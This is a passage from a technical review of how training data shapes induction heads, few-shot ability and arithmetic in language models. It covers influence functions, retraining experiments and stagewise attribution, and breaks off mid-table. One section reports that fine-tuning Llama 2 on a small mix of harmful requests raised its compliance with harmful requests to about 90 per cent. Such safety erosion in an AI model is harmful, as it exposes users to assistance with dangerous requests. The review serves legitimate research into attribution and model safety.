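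In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) traced influence through the training steps of much smaller models that learned arithmetic from scratch. Half of the training data was web text and half was synthetic arithmetic of four kinds. In a model with 152 million parameters, they deleted one kind of arithmetic at a time, starting from a checkpoint where the skill was just appearing. They tested the model on 200 problems that combined two operations in an order it had never seen.

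| Deleted data | Problems solved (of 200) |
|---|---|
| Random blocks | 148 |
| Verbal procedures | 144 |
| Code traces | 139 |
| Single facts, such as 88 × 2 = 176 | 126 |
| Worked examples | 0 |

The verbal procedures and code traces could not replace the worked examples, although they describe the same kinds of calculation. Only the worked examples had the same format as the test, so without them the model may have failed to learn the format, the calculation or both. A procedure given in one format may therefore be of little use in another, at least for a model this small. Lee and colleagues also found worked examples and single facts over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks, much as Ruis and colleagues found for code in their rankings.

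### From procedures to few-shot ability

The procedural finding suggests one way few-shot ability could arise. Using demonstrations is a kind of procedure, in which the model works out how the inputs relate to the answers and applies the same relation to a new input. If models learn procedures from documents that carry them out, they could learn this one from any text whose later passages follow a pattern set by earlier ones. The parallel phrases that Chen, Zhao and colleagues studied are an example. Learning from such text would also explain why supportive documents need not share a task's subject.

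But Ruis and colleagues found a narrower effect. Documents had similar influence on questions of the same type, but their influence on questions of different types was mostly unrelated. A page with the slope formula helps a model answer questions about slopes, whereas a general ability to use demonstrations should depend on documents that help with many unrelated tasks. The finding fits at least as well with the account of Xie and colleagues, in which the model learns each task in pretraining and demonstrations only help it identify which task to perform. The prompts contained no demonstrations, so the experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities.

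Another limitation is that the models might rely on rare documents missing from the sample of 5 million, as Ruis and colleagues acknowledge. They think this is unlikely for simple arithmetic, because the documents they found were relevant and had similar effects across questions. Those reasons don't apply to few-shot ability, because nobody knows in advance what a relevant document looks like.

Both surveys also excluded the attention parameters, and therefore the attention heads most closely linked to few-shot learning. Including these parameters would not be enough. Grosse and colleagues point out that the influence formula cannot represent learning that requires several parameter matrices to change together, such as the formation of an induction head.

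The design could still be adapted to few-shot ability. Researchers could rank the same documents by their influence on several unrelated tasks, with and without demonstrations in the prompt, and look for those whose influence rises most with demonstrations. Documents that stood out for every task might support a general ability. If the documents differed from task to task, the demonstrations would more likely be helping the model use its knowledge of each task.

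## Retraining small models with the high-influence documents removed or repeated

In "Mechanistic Data Attribution", Chen and colleagues include the attention parameters that the two large surveys left out. They score training sequences by their influence on a single attention head, then retrain the model with the top-ranked sequences removed or repeated. Their models are much smaller than those in the surveys, and they measure influence on the behaviour of an induction head rather than on the answer to a task. The results are therefore evidence about few-shot ability only to the extent that induction heads contribute to it.

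### A score for one attention head

Chen and colleagues keep the influence formula but replace the query's loss with a measure of how strongly the head copies. They generate blocks of random tokens and repeat each block, so that the second copy offers many chances to copy. In the sequence "K 7 m K 7", for example, the token to copy after the second "7" is "m". The measure is

f(θ) = average over sequences of Σₜ rₜ · u(yₜ),

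where rₜ is the head's output at position t, yₜ is the token to copy, and u(yₜ) is the vector that the model uses to compute its score for that token. Each product is the amount by which the head directly raises the score of the right token.

They also restrict every gradient to the head's own parameters:

score(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ g_z.

The minus sign turns f into a loss, so a positive score means giving sequence z more weight would make the head copy more strongly. H is the EK-FAC approximation of the curvature for the head's parameters alone.

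A head has four parameter matrices. The query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens receive attention, and the value and output matrices determine what information the head passes on from them. Chen and colleagues treat the query and key matrices as one block, because attention depends on the product of their outputs. They treat the value and output matrices as separate blocks and add the scores of all three blocks.

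This restriction reduces the computation the search needs, but it misses indirect effects. A sequence that mainly trains the previous-token head, an earlier head that the induction head depends on, is not counted as helping the induction head. Chen and colleagues traced previous-token heads separately, using those heads' attention to the preceding token as the query.

### The retraining experiments

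Chen and colleagues trained four Pythia models from scratch with the original settings and random seed. They chose the strongest induction head in each model and scored every sequence from the part of training when that head formed, because a sample might have missed rare but important sequences.

| Model size (parameters) | Training steps covered | Sequences scored | Top sequences repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
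| 14 million | 1,000–1,999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 |
| 31 million | 0–1,199 | 1,228,800 | 120,000 |
| 70 million | 0–999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 |
| 160 million | 0–799 | 819,200 | 100,000 |

Each window is less than 1 per cent of Pythia's 143,000 training steps. Chen and colleagues say the interventions affect at most 10 per cent of the sequences, though the 100,000 repeated in the largest model are 12 per cent.

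To remove a sequence, they discarded its gradient during training. To repeat the top sequences, they inserted second copies at a chosen step between 600 and 900. At 1,024 sequences per step, 100,000 copies take up about 98 steps. As controls, they removed or inserted the same number of random sequences. They then tracked the head's attention to the correct earlier token in repeated random text.

Removing the top sequences delayed the head's formation or weakened it, while removing random ones made almost no difference. Repeating the top sequences made the head form sooner than inserting random ones did. The same was true of previous-token heads. All runs eventually reached similar levels.

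Chen and colleagues describe the removed sequences as "necessary" for the heads to develop, but the similar final levels show that removing them changed only when the heads developed. This conclusion is limited because the sequences were removed only within the window, so any model that caught up afterwards did so on data that again included sequences of the same kinds.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the method merely finds text with repeated phrases, which is easy to do without gradients. They built a control set with the same repeated two- and three-token phrases as the top sequences, matched for entropy (a measure of unpredictability) and type of source. The top sequences had a larger effect than this control set. They also had a larger effect than sequences chosen with a query that measured only where the head attends, so it matters that the query also covers what the head copies.

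A change in the tracked head could overstate the change in the model's overall ability to copy. In the 14-million-parameter model, sequences chosen for one induction head also affected the others, mostly in the same direction. But in the 160-million-parameter model, the interventions weakened some heads and strengthened others, and one head's score fell by 0.26.

### XML, LaTeX and meaningless strings

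The top-ranked sequences for the smallest model contain a lot of repetition, often over long distances. Chen and colleagues print these examples:

- **XML:** a file of colour settings in which each colour has a long code, and the codes share most of their characters.
- **LaTeX:** a question about topology that uses the same mathematical notation again and again.
- **Computer code:** a short PHP class, and a listing in which long, scrambled names recur.
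- **Database rows:** two nearly identical entries for a law degree at a Romanian university, each with the same web link of several hundred characters.
- **Meaningless text:** the letters "Aczg" repeated over and over.

Such text would train an induction head because, after the first few repetitions of "Aczg", copying predicts every later token and nothing else in the text helps. By contrast, distant context helped less with the sequences that Han and colleagues found in OPT's corpus than with random text.

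Chen and colleagues also scored sequences for two OLMo-2 models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The top sequences include a table of monthly figures, a numbered list of television episodes, and variations on the phrase "magnesium hydroxide chewable tablets". Larger models may therefore respond to repeated structure as well as exact repetition, but the evidence is a few examples printed in the paper. Chen and colleagues did not retrain the larger models because of the cost.

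### Why a few documents can dominate without being necessary

Chen and colleagues found that influence was distributed very unevenly. The top 10 per cent of sequences with positive scores accounted for up to half of the total positive influence. But when they discarded the gradients of a random 95 per cent of the sequences in the smallest model's window, the head's score still rose appreciably.

A simplified calculation shows how both results can be true. Suppose each training step strengthens the head in proportion to the average score of the sequences in its batch. Ordinary batches add 1 unit per step, and the head forms at 600 units. The top 10 per cent of sequences supply half of the total score, so their average score is five times the overall average.

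| Change to the training data | Average progress per step | Steps until the head forms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 600 |
| Remove a random 10% | 1 | 600 |
| Remove a random 95% | 1, with more noise | about 600 |
| Remove the top 10% | 0.56 | 1,080 |

Random removal makes each batch smaller but leaves its average unchanged. Removing the top sequences lowers the average, which delays the head's formation but doesn't prevent it. Removing one typical top sequence from a batch of 1,024 delays the head by about 0.004 steps. Removing even a sequence with 500 times the average score would delay it by only half a step.

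The calculation simplifies real training, where heads form abruptly rather than at a steady rate and the noise from smaller batches probably slows their formation. But it shows that an uneven distribution reflects how much sequences differ, not whether one can replace another.

There is direct evidence that other documents can substitute for high-influence ones. Chen and colleagues replaced the top sequences from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with top sequences from earlier or later in training, and these replacements consistently worked better than random ones. Ordinary text also provides plenty of practice at copying. Copying could predict nearly a third of the tokens that Şahin and colleagues took from Pythia's corpus.

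The random 95 per cent removal left the usual share of repetitive text in the remaining 5 per cent, so it doesn't show that heads would form without such text. Şahin and colleagues came closer to testing this by training a model without the copying signal. At step 5,000, its accuracy at repeating random tokens was 13.3 per cent, compared with 93.7 per cent after ordinary training. Removing the loss at the same number of random positions left accuracy at 93.5 per cent. Over the full run, 12 of the ordinary model's 128 heads passed a strict threshold for induction-style attention, compared with only one in the model without the copying signal. Strong induction heads therefore depend on repetition in the training data, but that repetition is spread across so many documents that no particular document is needed.

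### Synthetic data from the same patterns

If structure matters more than content, artificial text with the same structure should also help. To test this, Chen and colleagues took the 2,000 top-ranked sequences from the smallest model and had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, describe their templates, which produced about 900 distinct patterns. DeepSeek-V3 then wrote a short program for each one to generate new examples.

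They inserted between 10,000 and 100,000 of these examples while the heads were forming, and compared head scores at the end of the window:

| Model size (parameters) | Examples inserted | Baseline score | With synthetic data | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 100,000 | 0.432 | 0.485 | +12.3% |
| 31 million | 20,000 | 0.472 | 0.523 | +10.8% |
| 70 million | 20,000 | 0.304 | 0.352 | +15.8% |
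| 160 million | 10,000 | 0.508 | 0.558 | +9.8% |

The heads were still developing when these scores were measured. In the earlier experiments, heads reached similar levels regardless of the intervention, so the gains probably mean that the heads formed faster, not that they were stronger at the end of training.

The largest model's own patterns raised its score by only 2.6 per cent, less than patterns from the smallest model did. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the same structures drive the heads at every size. That would explain why patterns transfer between models, but not why the smallest model's patterns worked better than the largest model's own. The difference may come from chance or from how well DeepSeek-V3 described each set.

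In a separate test on the smallest model, synthetic examples outperformed real top-ranked sequences when Chen and colleagues inserted up to 50,000, but real sequences did better at 100,000. Chen and colleagues suggest that the synthetic examples had become too repetitive because they all came from a limited set of templates.

The added data did not noticeably harm the models in other ways. In three Pythia models, loss on Wikipedia text and on the answers to factual questions closely followed the baseline. Neither check measures how much demonstrations help a model.

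### What the in-context learning score can show

Chen and colleagues measure in-context learning with a version of Olsson and colleagues' score, which subtracts the average loss over the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia text from the loss at the 500th token. The score improved sooner when they made induction heads form earlier, and got worse when they delayed the heads. They describe this as direct causal evidence that induction heads underlie in-context learning.

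The evidence about the score is convincing, but better copying can improve the score without improving few-shot accuracy. When Şahin and colleagues calculated a similar score only at positions where copying could not give the right token, the ordinary model's sudden improvement disappeared, and its score was not significantly different from that of the model trained without the copying signal.

Running the same calculation on the retrained Pythia models would show whether the top sequences improved anything besides copying. Testing the models on tasks with and without demonstrations would be even more direct, but models this small may do too badly on most tasks to show a difference.

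### Which heads carry few-shot accuracy

Chen and colleagues cite an experiment on much larger models to connect induction heads with few-shot tasks. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) disabled the heads with the strongest induction-style attention in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They replaced each head's output with its average output on other text. As a control, they disabled the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

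One task was to label four-letter sequences "Foo" if they repeated a pair of letters, such as "X H X H", and "Bar" otherwise. Another was to label pairs of words by category, with "Foo" for a fruit and an animal and "Bar" for a piece of furniture and a profession. These are the accuracies with ten demonstrations, where guessing would score 50 per cent:

| Model and task | All heads working | 3% of heads disabled, strongest induction | 3% of heads disabled, random |
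|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, letters | 91.3% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, words | 99.4% | 69.4% | 98.3% |
| InternLM2-20B, letters | 88.1% | 72.5% | 84.1% |
| InternLM2-20B, words | 95.6% | 89.1% | 96.3% |

Crosbie and Shutova found similar effects on ordinary language tasks. In Llama-3-8B, disabling the 1 per cent of heads with the highest induction scores removed 64 per cent of the benefit of demonstrations on a task that involved judging whether sentences were subjective. Disabling random heads removed 12 per cent.

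Yin and Steinhardt argue that such experiments credit induction heads with effects that function vector heads produce. In seven of their 12 models, no head ranked in the top 2 per cent both as an induction head and as a function vector head. But the strongest heads by one measure typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile by the other, so disabling the top induction heads can also remove some of the model's ability to represent the task. When they left the strongest function vector heads intact, disabling induction heads had little effect in models above a billion parameters.

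Crosbie and Shutova did not include this control, but they ran a more specific test. They left the heads working and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier in the prompt. Accuracy on the letter and word tasks usually fell about as much as when they disabled the heads completely, and in InternLM2-20B it often fell further. They conclude that these heads work mainly through induction.

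This doesn't rule out the other explanation, because function vector heads can have the same attention pattern. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the most important heads in GPT-J attend most strongly to the answers in the demonstrations, and that several of them show no induction pattern on repeated random tokens. Blocking attention to earlier answers could therefore stop a head from representing the task, and not just from copying.

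The choice of tasks may explain part of the disagreement. A model is unlikely to answer "Foo" unless it copies the word from the prompt, so copying should matter more for Crosbie and Shutova's tasks than for a task such as naming a country's capital. The model that Şahin and colleagues trained without a copying signal fits this explanation, since it did badly on sentence-level tasks where the answer often appeared in the demonstrations. Disabling induction heads but not function vector heads on the "Foo" and "Bar" tasks would test the explanation directly.

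Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads and function vector heads had similar effects on few-shot accuracy in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, and that the gap in favour of function vector heads widened as models grew. The models that Chen and colleagues retrained are in the size range where induction heads are most likely to matter. Their results may therefore help explain few-shot ability in those models without applying to a model the size of OPT-6.7B.

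### Could faster induction heads still help?

Documents that train induction heads could also contribute to few-shot ability indirectly. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appear around step 1,000 in Pythia models, and function vector heads around step 16,000. Many function vector heads begin with high induction scores, which fall as their function vector scores rise, and no heads changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction is a stepping stone to function vector heads. If so, a model that learns induction earlier might also gain few-shot ability earlier.

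The training experiment by Şahin and colleagues makes this less likely. Function vector heads still developed in the model without the copying signal, and they mattered for its accuracy. On tasks where the demonstrations did not contain the right answer, this model began to improve at about the same time as the ordinary one. A comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends. However, some weak induction-style attention survived in these models, so a little induction may still be useful early on.

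In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) tested the idea in practice by adding synthetic copying exercises to pretraining. Each exercise was 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. At the start of training, they inserted an exercise before half of the ordinary sequences, then gradually reduced the rate to zero. They trained models with 130 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters, using the same amount of computation with and without the exercises.

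The exercises reliably increased induction activity but not few-shot scores. On 14 standard benchmarks, the 500-million-parameter model averaged 23.9 per cent with the exercises and 23.6 per cent without them. With averages this low, a difference would be hard to detect. On 19 simpler tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, the best billion-parameter model was the one trained only on natural text.

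Sabry and Belz also disabled the top 2 per cent of induction heads in each layer. This reduced few-shot performance more than disabling random heads did, and the relative drop was largest in the models trained only on natural text. They conclude that the exercises had spread induction across more heads without making the models depend on it more. They do not appear to have excluded function vector heads from the heads they disabled, so the drop could partly come from the overlap Yin and Steinhardt describe between the two types of head.

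The synthetic data from Chen and colleagues might do better, because the templates they extracted from real documents are more varied than random tokens. But the experiment shows that higher induction scores do not establish a gain in few-shot ability. Their method accepts any smooth measure of a head's behaviour, so researchers could also use it to trace function vector heads. The query could be how much a head's task representation raises the probability of the right answer when the demonstrations have shuffled labels. Retraining without the top sequences for that query and measuring few-shot accuracy would test the documents' contribution much more directly.

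## When in training a document matters

Han and colleagues scored the text in OPT's corpus with the finished model, while Chen and colleagues searched the steps during which Pythia's induction heads formed. The choice of stage can change the result, because the same example may help a model at one stage of training and hurt it at another, and a single score computed at the end can miss both effects.

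### Dog and sparrow

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a small network that learns about eight objects, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. Given an object's identity, the network predicts 15 features, some of which related objects share. It has two layers and no nonlinear steps, so its training can be described with equations as well as measured.

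The network learns broad distinctions before narrow ones. It first separates animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats. While it is learning to separate animals from plants, giving the dog more weight in training lowers the network's loss on the sparrow, because both are animals, and raises its loss on the pine. Once the network starts to separate mammals from birds, giving the dog more weight raises the loss on the sparrow.

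The equations suggest why. Extra weight on the dog strengthens the distinction between animals and plants in the data, so the network learns it sooner, which improves its predictions about the sparrow. But the extra weight also shifts the network's representation of animals toward the dog, so the network attributes some mammal features to the sparrow. This does the most harm after the network has learned what animals have in common but before it can tell birds from mammals.

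By the end of training, the network predicts the sparrow's features correctly, so the gradient of the sparrow's loss is close to zero. Any score that multiplies this gradient by the dog's gradient is then close to zero too. Someone who computed such a score only on the finished network would conclude that training on the dog had no effect on the network's predictions about the sparrow.

Adding up scores from many checkpoints, as TracIn does, only partly solves this problem, because the early help and later harm can cancel out. Lee and colleagues point out that the total may still describe the overall effect correctly while hiding the dog's role at each stage.

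As a check on these results, the network was retrained without the dog. Throughout training, the differences between this run and the original in loss on the other objects followed the same pattern as the equations. Other runs left out the dog for only 100 passes over the data at a time. This raised the network's loss on the cat most at around pass 3,000 and lowered it most at around pass 6,000. The critical period for the sparrow came earlier, as expected, because the network separates mammals from birds before it separates dogs from cats. These brief removals show only the immediate effect, since the comparison covered just the 100 passes without the dog.

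### The Bayesian influence function

The ordinary influence function assumes that training has reached a minimum, which isn't true of a checkpoint from the middle of training. The Bayesian influence function avoids this assumption by looking at many parameter settings near the checkpoint instead of just one. For a training example z and a query q, it is the negative covariance of their losses over these settings:

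BIF(z, q) = −Cov(L(z, θ), L(q, θ)).

A sampler finds the settings by taking small, noisy steps from the checkpoint. The training gradient steers these steps toward settings that fit the data, and a penalty keeps them close to the checkpoint.

For example, suppose that three nearby settings give losses of 1, 2 and 3 on the dog and 2, 3 and 4 on the sparrow. The two losses rise together, and their covariance is 1. More weight on the dog favours settings where its loss is low, and the sparrow's loss is low there too. The Bayesian influence is −1, and the negative sign means that the dog helps. If the sparrow's losses were 4, 3 and 2 instead, the influence would be +1 and the dog would hurt. The covariance is easier to think about, since it is positive when an example helps.

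The method doesn't need to invert a Hessian. When the assumptions of the ordinary influence function hold, the two methods agree in the limit of large datasets. It needs no initial computation to fit the curvature, but each query takes more compute, so it is better suited to studying a small set of texts at many checkpoints than to searching a whole corpus. For text that the model hasn't reached yet, it estimates the effect of introducing that text.

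### Why influence can peak or change sign

Lee and colleagues use singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings fit equally well. The theory predicts that a model can shift abruptly between phases as it learns, where a phase is a group of settings that solve the problem in a similar way. Midway through a transition, the settings near a checkpoint are a mixture of the old phase and the new one.

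Let p be the share of settings in the new phase. The covariance then splits into two parts:

Cov = [(1 − p) Cov_old + p Cov_new] + p(1 − p)(a_old − a_new)(b_old − b_new).

The part in square brackets is the within-phase influence, the average of the covariances inside each phase. The rest is the between-phase influence, which arises because both losses change when the model moves from one phase to the other. Here a and b are the average losses on z and q in each phase.

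Suppose that z helps q slightly in the old phase (a covariance of 0.2) and hurts it slightly in the new one (−0.2), and that the transition lowers both losses by 2.

| Share of settings in the new phase | Within-phase part | Between-phase part | Total covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 100% | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |

The total peaks during the transition because p(1 − p) is largest when the phases are equally common. It ends with the opposite sign because the two phases have different covariances. The peak is highest for examples whose losses change most, so it can identify the text most characteristic of a transition.

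In the toy experiment, influence does peak and change sign, but the results don't fully fit this explanation. Learning to separate mammals from birds lowers the loss on both the dog and the sparrow, so the between-phase part should be positive, meaning the dog helps. Yet the dog did the most harm to the sparrow at that transition. The harm must therefore come from the within-phase part, or from features of ordinary training that the theory leaves out. Lee and colleagues describe the link between their Bayesian theory and ordinary training as the main theoretical gap.

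The measured Bayesian influence closely matched the retraining results, though the sampler settings were chosen to give the best match. The equations and a damped version of the ordinary influence function showed similar patterns.

### Induction tokens in Pythia

Lee and colleagues then measured influence between individual tokens at the public checkpoints of Pythia-14M, using 600 short sequences. They called a token an induction token if it completed a pair of tokens that had occurred earlier in the text. They replaced the covariance with a correlation, which was more stable, and averaged the correlation over pairs of different tokens.

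The influence of induction tokens on one another changed direction at about step 128, grew stronger until about step 30,000 and then fell. The influence between other types of token also changed. Opening and closing brackets helped each other very early in training but later interfered with each other, as the model learned to tell them apart.

The turn at step 128 comes well before Pythia's induction heads, which appear around step 1,000 or later. One possible reason is that the definition of an induction token includes common word pairs. The second "of the" in a text qualifies, for example, but a model can predict "the" after "of" without using the earlier occurrence.

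A second experiment avoids this problem. Lee and colleagues trained their own copy of Pythia-14M, saved it every 100 steps, and measured influence between sequences of random tokens whose second half repeated the first. The sequences had no tokens in common, so only copying could link them. Influence between the repeated halves rose sharply just after the induction heads began to form, while influence involving the unrepeated halves stayed low.

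One experiment tested whether timing affects what a model learns. Models with 3 million parameters were each trained for 15,000 steps, with the loss on induction tokens quadrupled during one 500-step window. The window began at step 0, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 or 5,000, depending on the model. All the models had the same starting parameters and saw the data in the same order.

Without extra weight, the induction heads formed at around step 7,000. Extra weight in the earliest windows delayed the heads or prevented stable ones from forming. Extra weight in the window that began at step 2,000 made little difference to the timing, but the heads stayed strong for longer. In later windows, it made the heads form sooner, in some cases by step 5,000. Influence measurements in the unmodified model had suggested the same result, because the positive influence of induction tokens on one another became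 much stronger after about step 2,000.

This is good evidence that timing matters for induction heads, but it comes from a single starting point and a very small model. Lee and colleagues also measured the strength of the heads rather than accuracy on few-shot tasks.

### A steady supply and changing readiness

Chen and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this. They divided the steps during which Pythia-14M formed its induction heads into intervals of 100, and found that the useful sequences were spread evenly across the intervals and that sequences from different intervals were interchangeable. If timing matters so much, one might expect the most useful documents to cluster just before the heads form.

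But the two results concern different things. Pythia's training text is shuffled, so every interval contains roughly the same mixture of documents, including repetitive ones, but how much the model can learn from them changes during training. Suppose every batch contains ten sequences that exercise copying. If each sets the heads back by 1 unit early in training, strengthens them by 3 units while they are forming, and has no effect later, the ten sequences together contribute −10, then 30, then 0 units per batch.

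In their replacement test, Chen and colleagues changed the documents but kept the model's training stage the same, whereas Lee and colleagues changed the stage and kept the type of text the same.

Researchers still disagree somewhat about what happens before the heads form. Chen and colleagues propose that the heads form suddenly once steadily accumulating practice passes a threshold. If so, extra practice should help whenever it comes, but in the experiment by Lee and colleagues, extra practice did harm when it came too early.

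The retraining experiments on Pythia can't settle this because none of them added repetitive text very early. In Pythia-14M, Chen and colleagues inserted it at step 900, shortly before the heads' rapid growth between steps 1,200 and 2,000. In the three larger models, they inserted it at least two-thirds of the way through the period they studied. Natural sequences worked better when spread over steps 900 to 1,400 than when inserted all at once after step 900. Chen and colleagues attribute this to smoother training, but another possible reason is that more of the text came when the model was ready to learn from it.

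Early practice isn't always harmful, however. Sabry and Belz increased induction activity with copying exercises, but they phased the exercises out gradually, whereas Lee and colleagues removed the extra weight after 500 steps.

### Why OPT and Pythia returned different text

Timing may also help explain why the search in OPT returned text with more rare tokens and in which distant context was less useful, while the search in Pythia returned repetitive text. But the two searches also differed in almost every other respect.

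| | OPT search | Pythia search |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 6.7 billion parameters | 14 million to 160 million parameters |
| Stage of training | Finished model | Induction heads forming |
| Query | Loss on the answers to few-shot tasks | Copying by one attention head |
| Gradients | Whole model | One attention head |
| Scoring rule | Cosine similarity | Influence function with EK-FAC |
| Unit scored | Groups of four sequences | Single sequences |

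The texts may also differ less than they seem to. Han and colleagues compared average measurements, whereas Chen and colleagues described examples they had read. A page that repeats "Aczg" has a very low Zipf's coefficient because it uses a few tokens about equally often. Distant context also does little to make the page easier to predict, since the nearest 128 tokens already show the pattern. By both measures it would resemble the text from OPT. The conflict concerns text that repeats over long distances, such as the XML file with its long colour codes, which distant context should make much easier to predict. Calculating both measures for the Pythia sequences would show how far the two sets differ.

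#### Task loss or head behaviour

The most direct explanation is that the queries differ. If the query measures how well a head copies repeated tokens, we would expect attribution to find text full of repeated tokens. The few-shot loss depends on copying and on much else, including function vector heads.

Results within the Pythia study support this explanation. In Pythia-14M, the top sequences for different induction heads overlapped heavily with each other but much less with those for non-induction heads. The model, the stage of training and the scoring rule were similar, so changing the target was enough to change the documents. Chen and colleagues also tried the method on features, which are patterns of activity that a separate network extracts from a model. In Pythia-70M, the method traced one feature to text full of mathematical notation and another to text with many line breaks.

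#### Finished model or forming heads

The stage of training probably matters too. A model that already copies well has little left to learn from repetition. At each position, the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's score for the correct token has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. A copied token with a probability of 0.99 therefore contributes 0.01, while an unfamiliar token with a probability of 0.10 contributes 0.90. In a finished model, the hard tokens in a repetitive page can outweigh dozens of copied ones. A search for text the model can still learn from might well return rare tokens and difficult context.

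*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) makes the related point that the examples that have most influenced a model need not be the best ones to train it on next. Han and colleagues looked for examples to train on next, so their results are compatible with OPT having learned to use demonstrations from repetitive text much earlier.

Research on Pythia's training as a whole offers only limited support for this explanation. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, measured how far a training step on each text moves the parameters toward their final values:

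contribution = ‖θ_final − θ_before‖² − ‖θ_final − θ_after‖².

Nishida and colleagues found that literature contributed more early in training, and scientific and technical text contributed more later. The most difficult fifth of texts accounted for about 25 per cent of the contribution in the middle of training, but only about 20 per cent, its equal share, near the beginning and end. The kind of text that is most useful therefore changes during training, but they found no sign that a nearly finished model benefits especially from difficult text. However, they measured contribution as movement toward the final parameters, which isn't the same as improvement in few-shot ability, and they measured the overall difficulty of a text, not how much distant context helps.

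#### Scoring rule and model size

The scoring rule could strengthen either effect. While the heads are forming, a page that offers a thousand chances to copy can have a much longer gradient than a page that offers ten. A longer gradient raises a page's influence score but doesn't affect its cosine similarity. Cosine similarity can therefore still rank a repetitive page highly in a finished model, even if the page's gradient is short by then. This means the stage of training explains the absence of repetitive text less well for the cosine search than it would for a search using influence functions.

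Model size is the weakest explanation, because the top sequences that Chen and colleagues found for OLMo-2 were also repetitive, and the larger OLMo-2 model is about the size of the OPT model. Size may still affect which kind of repetition matters. If the OLMo-2 examples came from finished models, they would also be evidence against the stage of training as the main cause, but Chen and colleagues don't appear to specify which checkpoints they used.

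No published study seems to have separated these causes, but Pythia's 154 public checkpoints would make this possible. Researchers could score the same sequences at two checkpoints, one from when the heads form and one from the end of training. Using both queries and both scoring rules at each checkpoint would give eight rankings. Measuring repetition, rare tokens and the benefit of distant context in each ranking would show whether the checkpoint, the query or the scoring rule most affects the kind of documents that rank highest. The smallest Pythia models would probably be unsuitable, because the model must be large enough to do the few-shot tasks.

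## Testing attribution methods where the right answer is known

The searches in OPT and Pythia returned different kinds of text. Comparing the two lists cannot show which is more accurate, because nobody knows which documents taught either model to use demonstrations. Researchers can check an attribution method only when they control the model's training data. They add or remove known material, train the model, and see whether the method ranks that material highly.

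### An early warning

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Llama 2 and Mistral, on small datasets. They tested two approximations of the influence function, DataInf and LiSSA, and a plain comparison of gradients. Their alternative to these methods was representation similarity, which compares the model's internal state at the last token of the query with its state at the last token of each training example.

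In one test, they mixed 20 harmful requests with harmless ones. Fine-tuning on such a mixture raised the rate at which Llama 2 complied with harmful requests from 0.24 to about 90 per cent, while harmless examples alone left it at 0.48 per cent. The harmful examples were therefore responsible as a group. Li and colleagues then checked how often one of them ranked first for a harmful answer from the fine-tuned model:

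| Share of harmful examples | Plain gradients | LiSSA | DataInf | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| 25% | 29.2% | 40.8% | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| 8% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 7.3% | 97.7% |

The first column shows how often a random choice would be right. In the last row, DataInf did no better than guessing, and the other two gradient scores did far worse. A score can only do far worse than guessing if it ranks the same few harmless examples at the top for nearly every query. Examples with very large gradients could cause this, because the scores as the study defines them don't correct for gradient size, but the study doesn't test this explanation.

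Li and colleagues suggest three causes for the poor results. Damping nearly cancels the correction for curvature. The scores also changed erratically during fine-tuning, which makes it hard to say when a model has converged. The third cause, which they consider the most fundamental, is that a change in parameters need not match a change in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless and harmful examples moved the parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful examples made the model comply.

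The last argument is weaker than it looks because distance doesn't measure direction. An influence function can predict very different effects for two changes of equal length in different directions.

In another test, they assumed that the most influential examples for a query are those of the same class, such as sentences that express the same emotion. This assumption favours representation similarity, which selects texts that the model represents in similar ways. But when they fine-tuned new models on the examples each method had selected, those trained on representation similarity's selections did better on two of the three datasets, so the method's advantage didn't come only from matching labels.

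Later studies tested K-FAC and EK-FAC, which Li and colleagues had left out. These studies also moved from fine-tuning to pretraining, and retrained models without the supposed source to confirm that it mattered.

### Remove, retrain, then search

Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. For each property they wanted to trace, they followed the same procedure:

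1. Find every sentence with the property and set those sentences aside.
2. Train one model on the full corpus and another without those sentences.
3. Keep only the test questions that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong.
4. Score a sample of 5 million training sentences for each of these questions, and count how many of the top ten have the property.

The third step is the main advance on earlier work because it checks that the model learned the answer from the sentences the method is supposed to find.

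Four of the properties were grammatical patterns. Each question was a pair of sentences, and the model had to give the correct one a higher probability:

- **Quantifiers after "there are":** "There are few cars", not "There are all cars".
- **Negative polarity:** "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore".
- **Question order:** "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?"
- **Reflexive pronouns:** "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself".

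The table gives the results for the largest corpus. Guessing would score 50 per cent on the pairs. The last three columns show what fraction of the top ten had the pattern.

| Pattern | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, pattern removed | Gradient cosine | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers | 98.1% | 91.3% | 76.7% | 77.8% | **85.5%** |
| Negative polarity | 86.0% | 54.0% | 34.5% | 45.2% | **50.9%** |
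| Question order | 58.7% | 44.5% | 37.1% | 15.4% | **50.4%** |
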